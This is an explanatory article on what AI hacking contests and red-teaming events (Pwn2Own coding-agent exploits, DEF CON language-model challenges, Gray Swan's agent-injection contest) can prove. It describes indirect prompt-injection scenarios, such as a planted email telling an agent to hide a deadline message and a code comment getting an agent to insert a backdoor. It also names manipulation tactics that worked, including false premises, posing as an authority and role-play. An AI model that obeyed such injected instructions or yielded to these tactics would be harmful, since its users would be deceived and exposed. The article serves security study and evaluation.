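# Hacking contests and public red-teaming events as evidence about AI security

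## What are these events, and what kinds of claim can they support?

Red-teaming means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. At hacking contests and public red-teaming events, outsiders do this to AI products, language models (the systems behind chatbots) or robots, under published rules and often for prizes. Computer security has had such contests for close to two decades. They spread to AI as companies connected language models to email, web browsers and programmers' code, where a successful attack can do more than produce embarrassing text. AI developers and government institutes sponsor some of the events and use the data. How much a result can prove depends on the kind of event, and a good deal on what the organisers recorded.

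These events fall into four main kinds. Live exploit contests are the closest to traditional hacking. At Pwn2Own, which the security company Trend Micro runs through its Zero Day Initiative, researchers break into fully patched commercial software live on stage. Conference red-teaming puts visitors in front of a language model for a few days. In 2023 and 2024, participants at DEF CON, a yearly hacker convention, wrote prompts meant to make models misbehave. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, followed these events. Online prompt-attack contests run on a website. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one example, the Arena platform, where the company Gray Swan pays people to trick AI systems. The fourth kind is the robot hacking challenge. VicOne (2026), a robot and car security firm, announced one for DEF CON in August 2026 in which teams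 attack simulated robots. Its format is capture the flag (CTF), in which the organisers prepare security puzzles and a team proves it has solved one by retrieving a hidden token.

### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its security rules should prevent. An exploit is a working method, usually code, that uses one or more vulnerabilities to achieve a forbidden result. The distinction matters because a flaw can exist in a product for years before anyone finds a way to use it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has no fix for because it did not know about it. Live exploit contests try to uncover zero-days, so the organisers tell vendors which categories of product are targets but not what the contestants have found.

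Afterwards, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor and publishes details only after a set time for repair, a process called coordinated disclosure. Pwn2Own allows 90 days, according to Trend Micro.

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is input by a user that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act (run code, send email, buy things) as well as write. Agents read a lot of material written by strangers, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page make the agent act against its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in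 the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) explains that injection attacks are possible because these models take in data and instructions through the same channel. In a jailbreak, the model's own user works around the developer's rules, whereas an injection comes from a third party and the user is often the victim.

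Every test of this kind also has a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, controls and wants. In the email scenario, the attacker controls a fixed portion of one message, can read the conversation up to that point, and knows exactly which action to trick the agent into taking. If the attacker knew less, the same agent would look safer even though no one had improved it.

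### Flaws in the software and flaws in the model

News that somebody "hacked an AI" can describe two different events, both of which can happen to a coding agent. A coding agent reads a programmer's project, edits its files and runs commands. It combines a language model with ordinary software: a program that passes commands to the computer, a sandbox that confines them, and a prompt that asks the programmer's permission before anything risky happens. Sandboxes and permission prompts are security boundaries, which are limits the system is supposed to enforce.

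Suppose a programmer opens a project prepared by an attacker, and a file in it causes the program around the model to run a command without showing the permission prompt. The model may have behaved perfectly, because the bug is in the surrounding code, where a vendor can find and fix the faulty lines. Pwn2Own pays for exploits of bugs like this. Under the rules summarised in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026), an entry must use something the contestant controls, such as a web page or a code repository, to exploit a vulnerability within the coding agent. Jailbreaks and model outputs that cross no security boundary are out of scope, as are vulnerabilities that require the user to have switched the agent into an unsafe or permission-free mode.

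Now suppose every boundary holds. The programmer asks the agent to fix a bug, but a comment in the code contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them and writes a backdoor (a concealed way in) into the project. The agent had permission to edit those files and nothing in the surrounding program failed, but the user is worse off than if the agent had crashed. Dziemian and colleagues give this as an example of the harmful actions in their contest.

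Some attacks need both a manipulated model and a software bug. For instance, an injected instruction gets the model to try a forbidden command, and a bug in the permission check lets the command through. The rules for Ireland appear to allow such an entry, since it crosses a boundary.

The distinction matters most for repair. A patch can permanently fix a software bug, but further training only makes a model less likely to obey a hidden instruction. NIST notes that designers may have to assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material. The two kinds of flaw also require different testers and test environments. CSET concluded from DEF CON 2024 that prompting a model and attacking the systems around it cannot substitute for each other, because they assess different things. A product can therefore do well in one kind of event and badly in the other.

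### Five claims of rising strength

People use contest results to support statements of very different strength. The table sets out five, with the evidence that each one needs.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This attack worked once | A demonstration that others can reproduce |
| This class of flaw exists | A known number of attempts, failures included |
| System A resists attack better than system B | Equal effort against both, and equally accurate scoring |
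| An attack costs about this much effort | A record of the attackers' hours and skill |
| Harm in the world is this likely | Data on real attackers |

Contests best support the modest claim that an attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof". A software exploit can be checked by running it again on a fresh copy of the product. Attacks on language models are harder to check because the models' output is partly random, so a prompt that succeeds now may fail a minute later. The organisers at DEF CON 2024 therefore made participants show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

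A reproduced failure is strong evidence that a system can produce a particular bad output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a procedure falsely reports a failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system is capable of the bad output by 1/ε. If the false alarm rate is one in a hundred, the odds rise by a factor of a hundred. The result doesn't show how often the output would appear in ordinary use.

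Saying that a class of flaw exists is a stronger claim. Strictly, one confirmed case is enough to prove it, but people usually mean that the weakness recurs in other products or tasks. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar distinction. It defines a vulnerability as any flaw that a threat can exploit, and an "exploitable vulnerability" as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions".

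Readers need the number of attempts to interpret a count of successful attacks, because scoring is imperfect. Many contests let a program or another language model decide whether an attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate (successes divided by attempts) as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. When α is zero, the expected rate equals FPR. A judge that wrongly counts one failure in 200 as a success will therefore report about 50 successes in 10,000 attempts against a system that nobody has broken. False positives from that judge could hardly account for 50 successes in 60 attempts.

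Contest results are most often misleading when they are used to compare two systems, because a difference in effort alone can produce a difference in results. If an attack works one time in a hundred, someone who tries it once has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries it 392 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published study with this disparity. Its researchers gave their own jailbreak method 392 responses per request to find a success, scored a rival method on a single response, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

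Scoring can also bias a comparison between two systems, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In one of their worked examples, half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured success rate is 60% for the system where the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes, and 46% for the one where it tends to miss successful attacks. Kaur makes the general point that a measured rate is a property of the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling together. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

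Participants in public contests choose their own targets, so some models may be attacked more than others. Organisers can reduce this imbalance a little. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that no model would attract more participants because of its reputation or its place at the top of the list. Dziemian and colleagues still warn that effort was uneven across models and scenarios.

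Estimating how much effort an attack takes requires a log of hours, including those of people who gave up, and some measure of skill. Few events collect this information. The prize is a poor substitute because the organiser sets it beforehand, and so is the length of the demonstration, because contestants at a live exploit contest build their exploits before they arrive. Attempt counts are of limited help, since one attempt may be a pasted variation that took four seconds and another may be an afternoon's work. Entry rules give at best a rough idea of skill. Childs writes that entrants to the 2026 contest in Ireland had to have earned at least $15,000 from the Zero Day Initiative over their lifetimes, apart from up to ten newcomers.

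Contests also give participants information that a real attacker would have to find. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider would need separate reconnaissance to learn, for example, which tools an agent has. A cost estimate based on one group of attackers may not hold for another. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

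The strongest claim is about harm, and no contest can establish it alone. The European Union defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size of the potential loss and the likelihood of the incident. That likelihood depends on whether anyone wants to attack and can reach the system, whether the attack works there, and whether somebody notices in time. A contest mainly provides evidence about whether the attack works.

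Evidence about the rest has to come from incidents. The Act also has a category for these, the "actively exploited vulnerability", which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the system owner's permission. Contestants have permission, so a contest win cannot meet that definition, however serious the bug. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, and *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares the category with the American concept of "known exploited" vulnerabilities. A forecast of harm would have to start from records of such exploitation.

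Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, not as real-world attack frequencies. Even "upper bound" needs some care. The attackers knew more than a stranger would, which raises the rate, but each had only one turn to act on the agent, so the test doesn't cover a patient criminal who can follow up on a first message.

### Contests beside bounties, penetration tests and benchmarks

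A contest is one of several ways to have a system attacked on purpose, and the others produce different records. A fixed benchmark is a set list of attacks that testers run against every model. Each model faces nearly equal effort, so a benchmark is the natural choice for comparing systems. But the attacks don't change, and defenders learn to stop them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presents contests as a remedy because human attackers adapt to the defences they face. However, nobody can repeat a contest with the same crowd on next year's model.

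In a commissioned penetration test, a client hires particular testers to attack a particular system. Three of the seven definitions in NIST's entry for *penetration testing* describe assessors "working under specific constraints", and one of those three adds that they use all available documentation, including source code. Because the client usually pays for time, this format is the most likely to leave a record of the testers' hours and skill. However, the report normally goes to the client, and the public may never see it.

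A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. Participants have no shared start time or ranking, and failed attempts aren't counted because people report only what they find. OpenAI (2026) runs one bounty for security vulnerabilities and another for AI safety problems that may not qualify as vulnerabilities, which is roughly the distinction between software and model drawn above. The safety bounty excludes jailbreaks and accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. That threshold makes reports easy to confirm, but it is a poor measure of danger. An injection that works one time in twenty would not qualify, but a criminal who sent it to a thousand agents would still expect about fifty victims.

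The formats have begun to merge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan event called a public bug bounty, with large prizes and several AI developers as sponsors. Participants attack agents as companies deploy them, whereas Gray Swan's earlier contest used purpose-built scenarios.

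## What does a win at Pwn2Own prove about an AI product?

A win at Pwn2Own is strong evidence that somebody can break into a particular product, because the contest makes it hard to fake or exaggerate an attack. It is much weaker evidence about the language model inside the product, especially for coding agents, where the rules almost entirely exclude the model from the test.

### From registration to repair

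Under the Zero Day Initiative's rules for Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, contestants must register every target in advance. During registration they learn which version and configuration the organisers will install. Anyone attacking a coding agent must also describe the planned attack in detail, and the organisers can reject it. If several teams want the same target, a random draw decides their order.

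The draw affects the prize money, because the first team to break a target collects the full amount and later teams usually collect less for equally good work. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explains that later teams still earn full points towards the overall title, "Master of Pwn". A team with a bad draw can therefore earn less money than its rivals and still win.

At the contest, the target has the latest patches and runs in its default configuration. The contestant must attend in person and gets three attempts of ten minutes each. After a failed attempt, they can use what remains of the half hour to fix the exploit. An attack that the contestant launches must start with a single command and finish without further help. It succeeds if it retrieves secret information the organisers specified beforehand, or if it achieves arbitrary code execution, which means the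 attacker can run instructions of their choice on the target.

Competitors may spend weeks building an exploit before the contest, so the time limit tests only whether the finished exploit is reliable. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) notes that Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, is updated so often that a competitor may arrive with an exploit that no longer works on the latest version. A failed attempt can therefore mean that the product is well defended, or only that a recent update broke the exploit.

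A contestant who succeeds must immediately hand over the working exploit and a paper describing it. The paper must give the version attacked, any preconditions, the steps, and the faulty code with line numbers. The organisers disqualify any entry without this paper. Few red-teaming events collect such complete evidence.

The organisers then pass everything to the vendor, and the 90-day repair period begins. This period ended in mid-August for the bugs shown in Berlin in May 2026, and runs into January 2027 for those shown in Ireland. Until the details are published, outsiders can't repeat an attack and have to rely on the organisers' account. But the vendor can repeat it, and would have strong reason to object to a false claim.

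### The AI targets since 2025

Pwn2Own opened its first AI category in Berlin in May 2025. Sina Kheirkhah of Summoning Team was the category's first winner, earning $20,000 for breaking Chroma, a database that AI applications use to look up relevant text (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day One Results*, 2025). Seven of the contest's 28 zero-days came from the AI category (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025).

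Trend Micro highlights two findings from that year, both listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities (CVE). CVE-2025-49844 was a critical flaw in Redis, a widely used database. It was a "use-after-free" bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker who controls what is stored there next may be able to take over the program. CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets software inside containers (isolated packages that share one computer) use NVIDIA's graphics chips. The flaw gave attackers more privileges than they should have had. Neither bug involves fooling a language model, and security researchers knew both types of flaw long before chatbots existed.

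Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026 had four AI categories: AI databases, coding agents, NVIDIA products, and "local inference", which covers programs that run models on a user's own machine or connect applications to them. Pwn2Own Ireland in October had two, AI infrastructure and coding agents. The totals below cover every product in each contest. The 2026 figures come from *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026).

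| Contest | AI categories | Zero-days, all products | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, May 2025 | 1 | 28 | $1,078,750 |
| Berlin, May 2026 | 4 | 47 | $1,298,250 |
| Ireland, October 2026 | 2 | 98 | $1,262,000 |

Most of the Irish targets were phones, printers, smart-home devices and health gadgets, and one pair of contestants used seven zero-days on a Philips lighting hub alone. The difference between the last two rows is therefore not evidence that AI products became twice as insecure over the summer.

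Counting zero-days is also a strange way to measure weakness, because an attacker who needs more of them has usually met more obstacles. A well-defended product can therefore add more to the total than a poorly defended one. In Ireland, a team from VinSOC needed five zero-days to break Oracle's Autonomous AI Database, while Ikotas Labs, a Japanese company, needed one to break OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

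### Did every AI target fall in Berlin?

Security Affairs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Day One* (2026) reports two failed attempts, although the words "AI products fall" in its headline could easily be read to mean that all of them fell. The organisers' daily log allows a full check, but it uses a result type that needs explaining first.

A collision is an entry that works but uses a vulnerability the vendor already knew about or an earlier contestant had shown. If an entry combines several bugs and only some were already known, the organisers count it as part success and part collision. The table uses these categories to sort every entry against an AI product, based on the results Childs posted on each of the three days.

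| Target | Day One | Day Two | Day Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Viettel: failure; Compass Security: win; Doyensec: collision | Summoning Team: win | Ikotas Labs: win |
| Anthropic Claude Code | Viettel: collision | Summoning Team: collision | Compass Security: collision; Out Of Bounds: collision |
| Cursor | none | Viettel: win; Compass Security: win | none |
| LiteLLM | k3vg3n: win; Ikotas Labs: collision | Out Of Bounds: part collision | none |
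| LM Studio | STARLabs: win; Qrious Secure: withdrawal | OtterSec: win | none |
| Ollama | none | Out Of Bounds: part collision | none |
| Chroma | Out Of Bounds: win | none | none |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Park Jae Min: failure | none | none |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | IBM X-Force: win; Interrupt Labs: failure | 0xDACA and Noam Trobishi: win | none |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Ikotas Labs: win; Yoseop Kim: win; Out Of Bounds: win | STARLabs: collision | none |

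Codex, Claude Code and Cursor are coding agents. LiteLLM passes an application's requests to a language model, LM Studio does much the same job as Ollama, and Megatron Bridge converts models between formats.

The sources differ on two small points. The Childs log for the second day lists Summoning Team's Claude target as "Claude Desktop", but the Childs schedule and the table list Claude Code, and Trend Micro also counts four teams against Claude Code. Trend Micro credits STARLabs with one of the Cursor wins, whereas the log and the schedule name Compass Security.

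There were 27 entries in total: 14 wins, two part collisions, seven collisions, three failures and one withdrawal. The organisers had offered 13 AI targets, of which contestants attempted ten and broke nine. The tenth, Oracle's database, survived because Park Jae Min could not get his exploit working in time, but it was broken at the Irish contest in October. Nobody attempted the other three, which included Postgres pgvector, a database extension, and Llama.cpp, another program for running models locally. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* lists both as targets.

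Not every AI target fell, though nine out of ten is hardly reassuring. The targets attacked were also not a representative sample of AI products, because the organisers chose the 13 targets and contestants then chose which of those to prepare for, presumably favouring those in which they had found a flaw.

Of the 26 entries that reached the stage, 23 (88%) worked. This figure measures how often a finished exploit runs on the day. It is not an attack success rate, because it leaves out failed searches for exploits. A researcher who studied Cursor for a month and found nothing would not appear in the contest log. The log also understates how many bugs the contestants found. An entry needs only one exploit, but according to Trend Micro, the teams attacking Megatron Bridge said they had found many.

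### What a collision means

All four attacks on Claude Code in Berlin worked, but none counted as a win, while Codex had three wins recorded against it. An advertisement that compared the two products by wins alone would be badly misleading. Compass Security broke all three coding agents in three days. The organisers recorded its attacks on Codex and Cursor as wins and its attack on Claude Code as a collision, but in each case a fully patched product ran the attackers' code.

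A collision is as bad as a win for someone using the product that week, because even if the vendor already knew about the bug, it had not yet shipped a fix that stopped the attack. Whether the vendor is at fault depends on when it found out. It has been slow if it learned of the bug months ago, but it has done nothing wrong if it learned of it from another contestant the previous afternoon. Trend Micro traces two of the four Claude Code collisions to bugs that had come up earlier in the same contest, and attributes this to the luck of the draw.

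Prize money doesn't rank the products by security either. The log shows that four collisions on Claude Code earned a total of $70,000, while two full wins on Cursor earned $45,000. The top prize for Cursor was lower, and the second team to break it received half that amount.

Collisions provide some information that a single win doesn't. When two teams separately bring the same bug, it was probably not very hard to find, and a criminal might find it too. But repeated collisions may also mean that few findable bugs are left. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, from how often they recapture marked animals. Four entries are too few to tell these explanations apart, and an estimate of the remaining bugs would only work if the teams had searched independently. Some may have started from the same published ideas.

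### The October results in Ireland

Codex and Claude Code returned as targets in Ireland, with a prize of $40,000 each. The organisers dropped Cursor. The infrastructure category consisted of Oracle's database, Chroma, pgvector, LiteLLM and Dynamo, which is software for serving models to many users.

Contestants hacked three AI products on the first day, according to *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026). Ikotas Labs broke Codex with one "argument injection" bug. Taisic Yun of Xint combined two flaws in LiteLLM to get a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. VinSOC broke the Oracle database. Ikotas Labs later also compromised the database, according to the Russian security press report *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (Antipov, 2026).

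The first-day schedule Childs published listed no entry against Claude Code, and neither Gibson nor Antipov mentions the product when reporting the final results. The schedule did list teams attacking Chroma and Dynamo, and a second team attacking LiteLLM. News reports mostly cover successes, so they don't provide the data for a table like the one for Berlin.

The result for Codex is the most informative of these, because contestants had already shown several of its bugs to OpenAI in May. Antipov puts the October payment at $40,000, which is the full prize. The organisers may reduce the prize for a bug that someone has already reported, so the full amount suggests that this one was new. At least one exploitable bug remained after whatever repairs OpenAI made over the summer. This is common in software, and the repairs may still have been useful, but fixing the bugs found at a contest doesn't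 show that a product has no others.

### Why the coding agents broke

Trend Micro traces the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to the same two causes: overly powerful developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users. Both can be described as failures at a trust boundary, the point where a system should check untrusted input before it reaches a component that can act on it.

Programming tools have many features that run commands automatically. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, has "hooks", which are scripts that run whenever a certain event occurs. These features save time for a programmer working on her own project. But a coding agent may use the same tools on a project that a stranger wrote, and the stranger could then use these features to run commands on someone else's computer.

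The permission prompt is supposed to be the check at the trust boundary, but Trend Micro points out that the user may be unable to judge the risk. Someone who has just downloaded a project knows little about what is in it, and may have opened it with an agent for that reason. If they click "yes" without understanding the question, the check has failed even though the software worked as designed.

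The few technical details that the organisers have released fit this account. They describe flaws that let outside material influence what a program does. Compass Security's bug in Codex belongs to a class in which a program fails to neutralise control characters in the text it receives. Childs reports that on the last day in Berlin, Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs abused an "external control" to make Codex open many calculators, the usual harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. In Ireland, Ikotas Labs used argument injection, in which text supplied by an attacker becomes an option in a command that the program runs.

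Indirect prompt injection involves a similar confusion, but this one occurs in ordinary code, where a rule that strips out control characters works every time.

The diagnosis comes from a Trend Micro researcher who helped disclose some of the AI bugs and could not discuss the details while vendors were fixing them. Still, similar bugs in three rival products are better evidence of a whole class of flaw than any single win would be. The main reason for caution is that, according to the same researcher, the general idea behind the Codex bugs was already known. Teams may have looked for the kind of bug they had read about, in which case other kinds could be just as common.

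### What the rules leave out

To win against a coding agent at Pwn2Own Ireland, a contestant had to run code outside the agent's sandbox and permission limits during a common use of the agent. The rules describe several scenarios. In one, the agent is already working in a folder the user trusts, and the contestant may give it only ordinary, harmless requests. In another, the agent starts up in the contestant's own project, which nobody has marked as trusted. The exploit must then work before the trust prompt appears or while it is on screen, and the contestant may not click "yes".

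The full rules exclude jailbreaks that cross no security boundary, as well as "prompts that coerce a model into performing malicious actions". Any prompts in an entry should also be "model-agnostic", meaning the attack should work regardless of which language model the agent uses. This seems to rule out the mixed attack described earlier, which needs both a manipulated model and a software bug, although Childs's shorter summary of the rules appeared to allow it.

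Because the contest requires an exploit to work with any model, a win doesn't show how well a particular model resists manipulation. Codex would still have lost to the argument injection bug even if OpenAI had trained a model that never obeyed hidden instructions. An agent with an easily manipulated model could also get through the contest unbroken because its sandbox held.

The rules don't explain the exclusion, but there are sensible reasons for it. The organisers collect vulnerabilities so that vendors can fix them, and no vendor can reliably fix a model's susceptibility to manipulation in 90 days. Because a model's output is partly random, the result of a ten-minute manipulation test would also depend a good deal on luck.

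The rule on intended functionality is harder to accept. A contestant may use Git hooks and similar features as a technique, but the entry must also exploit a separate vulnerability in the agent itself. Yet over-powerful tools are half of Trend Micro's explanation for why these agents are weak. If a stranger's project can run code just through the agent's normal use of such a tool, that is a serious problem for the user, but it does not qualify as an entry. An attack that relies on the user approving a risk they could not evaluate is also serious but does not qualify, because in the untrusted-project scenario the contestant may not grant trust at all.

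This is a reasonable way to decide which bugs to pay for, because it limits the contest to mistakes that a vendor can be expected to fix. But an attacker has no reason to respect the distinction. The rules also exclude an agent's extensions and connections to outside tools unless they come with the product, while an attacker would target the ones a user has added too.

Other AI targets have similar exclusions. For Megatron Bridge in Berlin, entries could not rely on "pickle", a file format that can run code when a program loads it, or on a setting that users can turn on to let a model's own code run. Both dangers are well known, so the organisers had little to learn from another demonstration, but a company that loads models from strangers would still have to worry about them.

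### How dangerous is a demonstrated attack?

Within these limits, a win proves that the version attacked at the contest had a real path to code execution (or, for some targets, to secret data) with its usual defences switched on. The vendor has the exploit as evidence. For a company that uses the product, this is reason enough to install the fix as soon as it is available. The finding no longer applies once the fix works, although the next version may have its own flaws, as the Codex example shows.

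How worrying a win is also depends on how easily attackers can reach the product, as Trend Micro's comments on the Berlin targets show. Many copies of Ollama are reachable from the internet, and strangers can already misuse a lot of them to run models. One of the bugs shown in Berlin would have let them into the underlying computer as well. LM Studio does a similar job and carried the same top prize of $40,000, but people usually run it where strangers can't reach it. The top prize for NVIDIA's Container Toolkit was $50,000, even though an attacker would need some access to a container first. Such a bug wouldn't let an outsider in by itself, but it can still matter a great deal because attackers often chain exploits together.

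All of these cases count as a "win". A buyer who wants to know their own exposure would need the preconditions that contestants describe in their papers, which belong to the organiser.

### The organiser's commercial interest

The organiser also has a commercial interest in the contest. Trend Micro, whose business brand is now TrendAI, obtains vulnerabilities through the contest and sells security products that can block attacks on them before the vendor releases a fix, which the industry calls virtual patching. Gibson quotes Childs as saying that knowing about the contest bugs helps the company protect its customers in this way. She also reports that the Zero Day Initiative's disclosure process protects those customers an average of 115 days ahead of the rest of the industry. She doesn't explain how the figure was calculated, and it is part of the company's sales pitch.

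Trend Micro benefits from both the bugs and headlines that make software look unsafe. Its rules give it the sole right to decide what counts as a successful entry, but vendors can check its decisions because they receive the exploits, and some of them are large companies with their own security teams. The organisers also publish failed attempts. The daily log for Berlin includes all three failures against AI products, including the one against Oracle.

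A vendor's money can also influence a contest. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, co-sponsored the Berlin contest, which allowed the organisers to raise the reward for breaking Firecracker, the AWS software that keeps customers' programs apart. Paying people more to attack your product is respectable, but it draws effort towards that product and away from others, which makes it even harder to compare results across targets.

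Trend Micro's interest is more likely to bias its general statements about AI than its record of who broke which products. In its article on Berlin, Trend Micro says the contest revealed "just how much of the AI stack remains exposed". The contest showed that nine products each had at least one flaw that skilled people could exploit after choosing their targets and preparing in advance. It collected no data on products that nobody attacked or researchers who found nothing, so it can't show how much of the rest of the stack is exposed.

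## What did the DEF CON language-model events find?

Unlike Pwn2Own, the DEF CON events of 2023 and 2024 tested language models themselves, judging the answers they gave to participants' prompts. Those models are now several generations old, so the success rates don't apply to current products. What the organisers learned about collecting and judging failures is more relevant today.

### The 2023 challenge

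The AI Village, a group that runs AI events at DEF CON, organised the August 2023 Generative Red Team challenge with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models built by Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks. The tasks ranged from extracting a hidden credit card number to getting a model to excuse human rights abuses. Contestants earned points for successes, and the top three each won a graphics card.

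According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, the event almost didn't happen because developers lost interest after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Strangers were already posting ChatGPT's embarrassing answers online, and the developers expected more of the same from the hackers. The organisers gave up in January 2023, but a small trial with 30 students in March and support from the White House science office brought the developers back. The organisers then tied each task to principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The final terms kept the models anonymous and delayed disclosure until six months after the convention.

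The published conversations carry no vendor labels, according to the organisers' transparency report, which OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces in part. The eight systems also differed widely. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a model with extra safety filters. The overall rates are averages across all eight, so a reader can't tell whether one weak model accounts for much of a bad result.

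### What the numbers count

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but 2,702 is 42% of 6,384. The slides don't explain the discrepancy, although the higher figure would be right if about 430 submissions went ungraded.

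The table combines the slides' conversation counts with acceptance rates that ITPro Today took from the transparency report.

| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make an arithmetic mistake | 1,668 | 76% |
| Assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden card number | 2,350 | more than half |
| Grant administrator access at a fictitious firm | 1,378 | more than half |
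| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority group inconsistently through overcorrection | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

These rates measure how often graders accepted a submission, which is different from how often attacks succeeded. Participants submitted a conversation only after deciding that it had worked, so a rejected submission is a disagreement between the participant and the grader, and a conversation in which the model refused may not appear in the data. The 20% for human rights could mean that the models resisted well and people submitted weak attempts, or that participants and graders had different ideas of what "excusing" an abuse involves.

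The acceptance rate is about 15% when calculated over all conversations. Even that figure understates the effort involved, because a conversation with twelve turns can contain twelve separate tries. The AI Village later advised other organisers to limit turns in the easier tasks, so that people would explore more and rely less on repeated prompting.

The methods that worked are more informative than the rates. ITPro Today reports that telling a model to ignore its previous instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 tries. Asking a question with a false premise worked much better. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, and the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Posing as an authority also helped. In CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a participant describes claiming to be a historian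 with a PhD until the model agreed that the First Amendment protects a right to violence.

The accounts differ on whether role-play worked. ITPro Today lists it among the familiar tricks that mostly failed, while the transparency report's summary lists it among the most successful strategies. Both could be true if the models had learned to recognise well-known role-play prompts but new ones still worked.

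According to the same summary, the successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People often tell chatbots about their opinions and circumstances and ask questions that contain mistakes, so someone who isn't attempting an attack could get a false answer the same way a contestant did. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompt hacks and more about chatbots confirming what users already believe. The data support her conclusion for misinformation but less so for secrets, since more than half of the submissions for the hidden card number also succeeded.

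### An invented volcano and a leaked card number

The organisers had planted the hidden card number, so a grader can check for a leak by comparing digits. Even one leak matters, because nobody can make the number secret again. The repair is fairly clear, since an engineer can keep the number somewhere the model can't reach.

Inventing places is another kind of failure. An 11-year-old at the event was delighted to get detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist. He knew it was invented, so the answer did him no harm, but it would harm someone who didn't know and relied on it. How often the model invents places in ordinary conversation is therefore what matters, and a contest can't measure that. This kind of failure also has no equally simple fix.

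The two failures can be hard to tell apart. CyberScoop describes a security consultant who asked a model for 16-digit numbers starting with certain digits and received what looked like a set of Visa card numbers. Language models are good at producing plausible strings, so those numbers may not have belonged to anyone. Unless one of them matched the planted number, the response was closer to a fabrication, like the volcano example, than to a leak.

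For other tasks, the graders first had to decide what a failure was. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about the usefulness of medicine. Chowdhury, also a judge, thought the model had ranked people by worth, since who gets to become a doctor isn't random. At a test event at Howard University a month earlier, an AI Village organiser had found submissions he couldn't grade because he lacked the cultural background. He concluded that one person could do the first sorting but final grades needed several people.

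In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues distinguish "consentive" risks, which people agree are unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private information, from "dissentive" risks, whose definition and seriousness people dispute. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The DEF CON tasks included both kinds, so a single acceptance rate for the whole event has no clear meaning.

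### From single prompts to flaw reports

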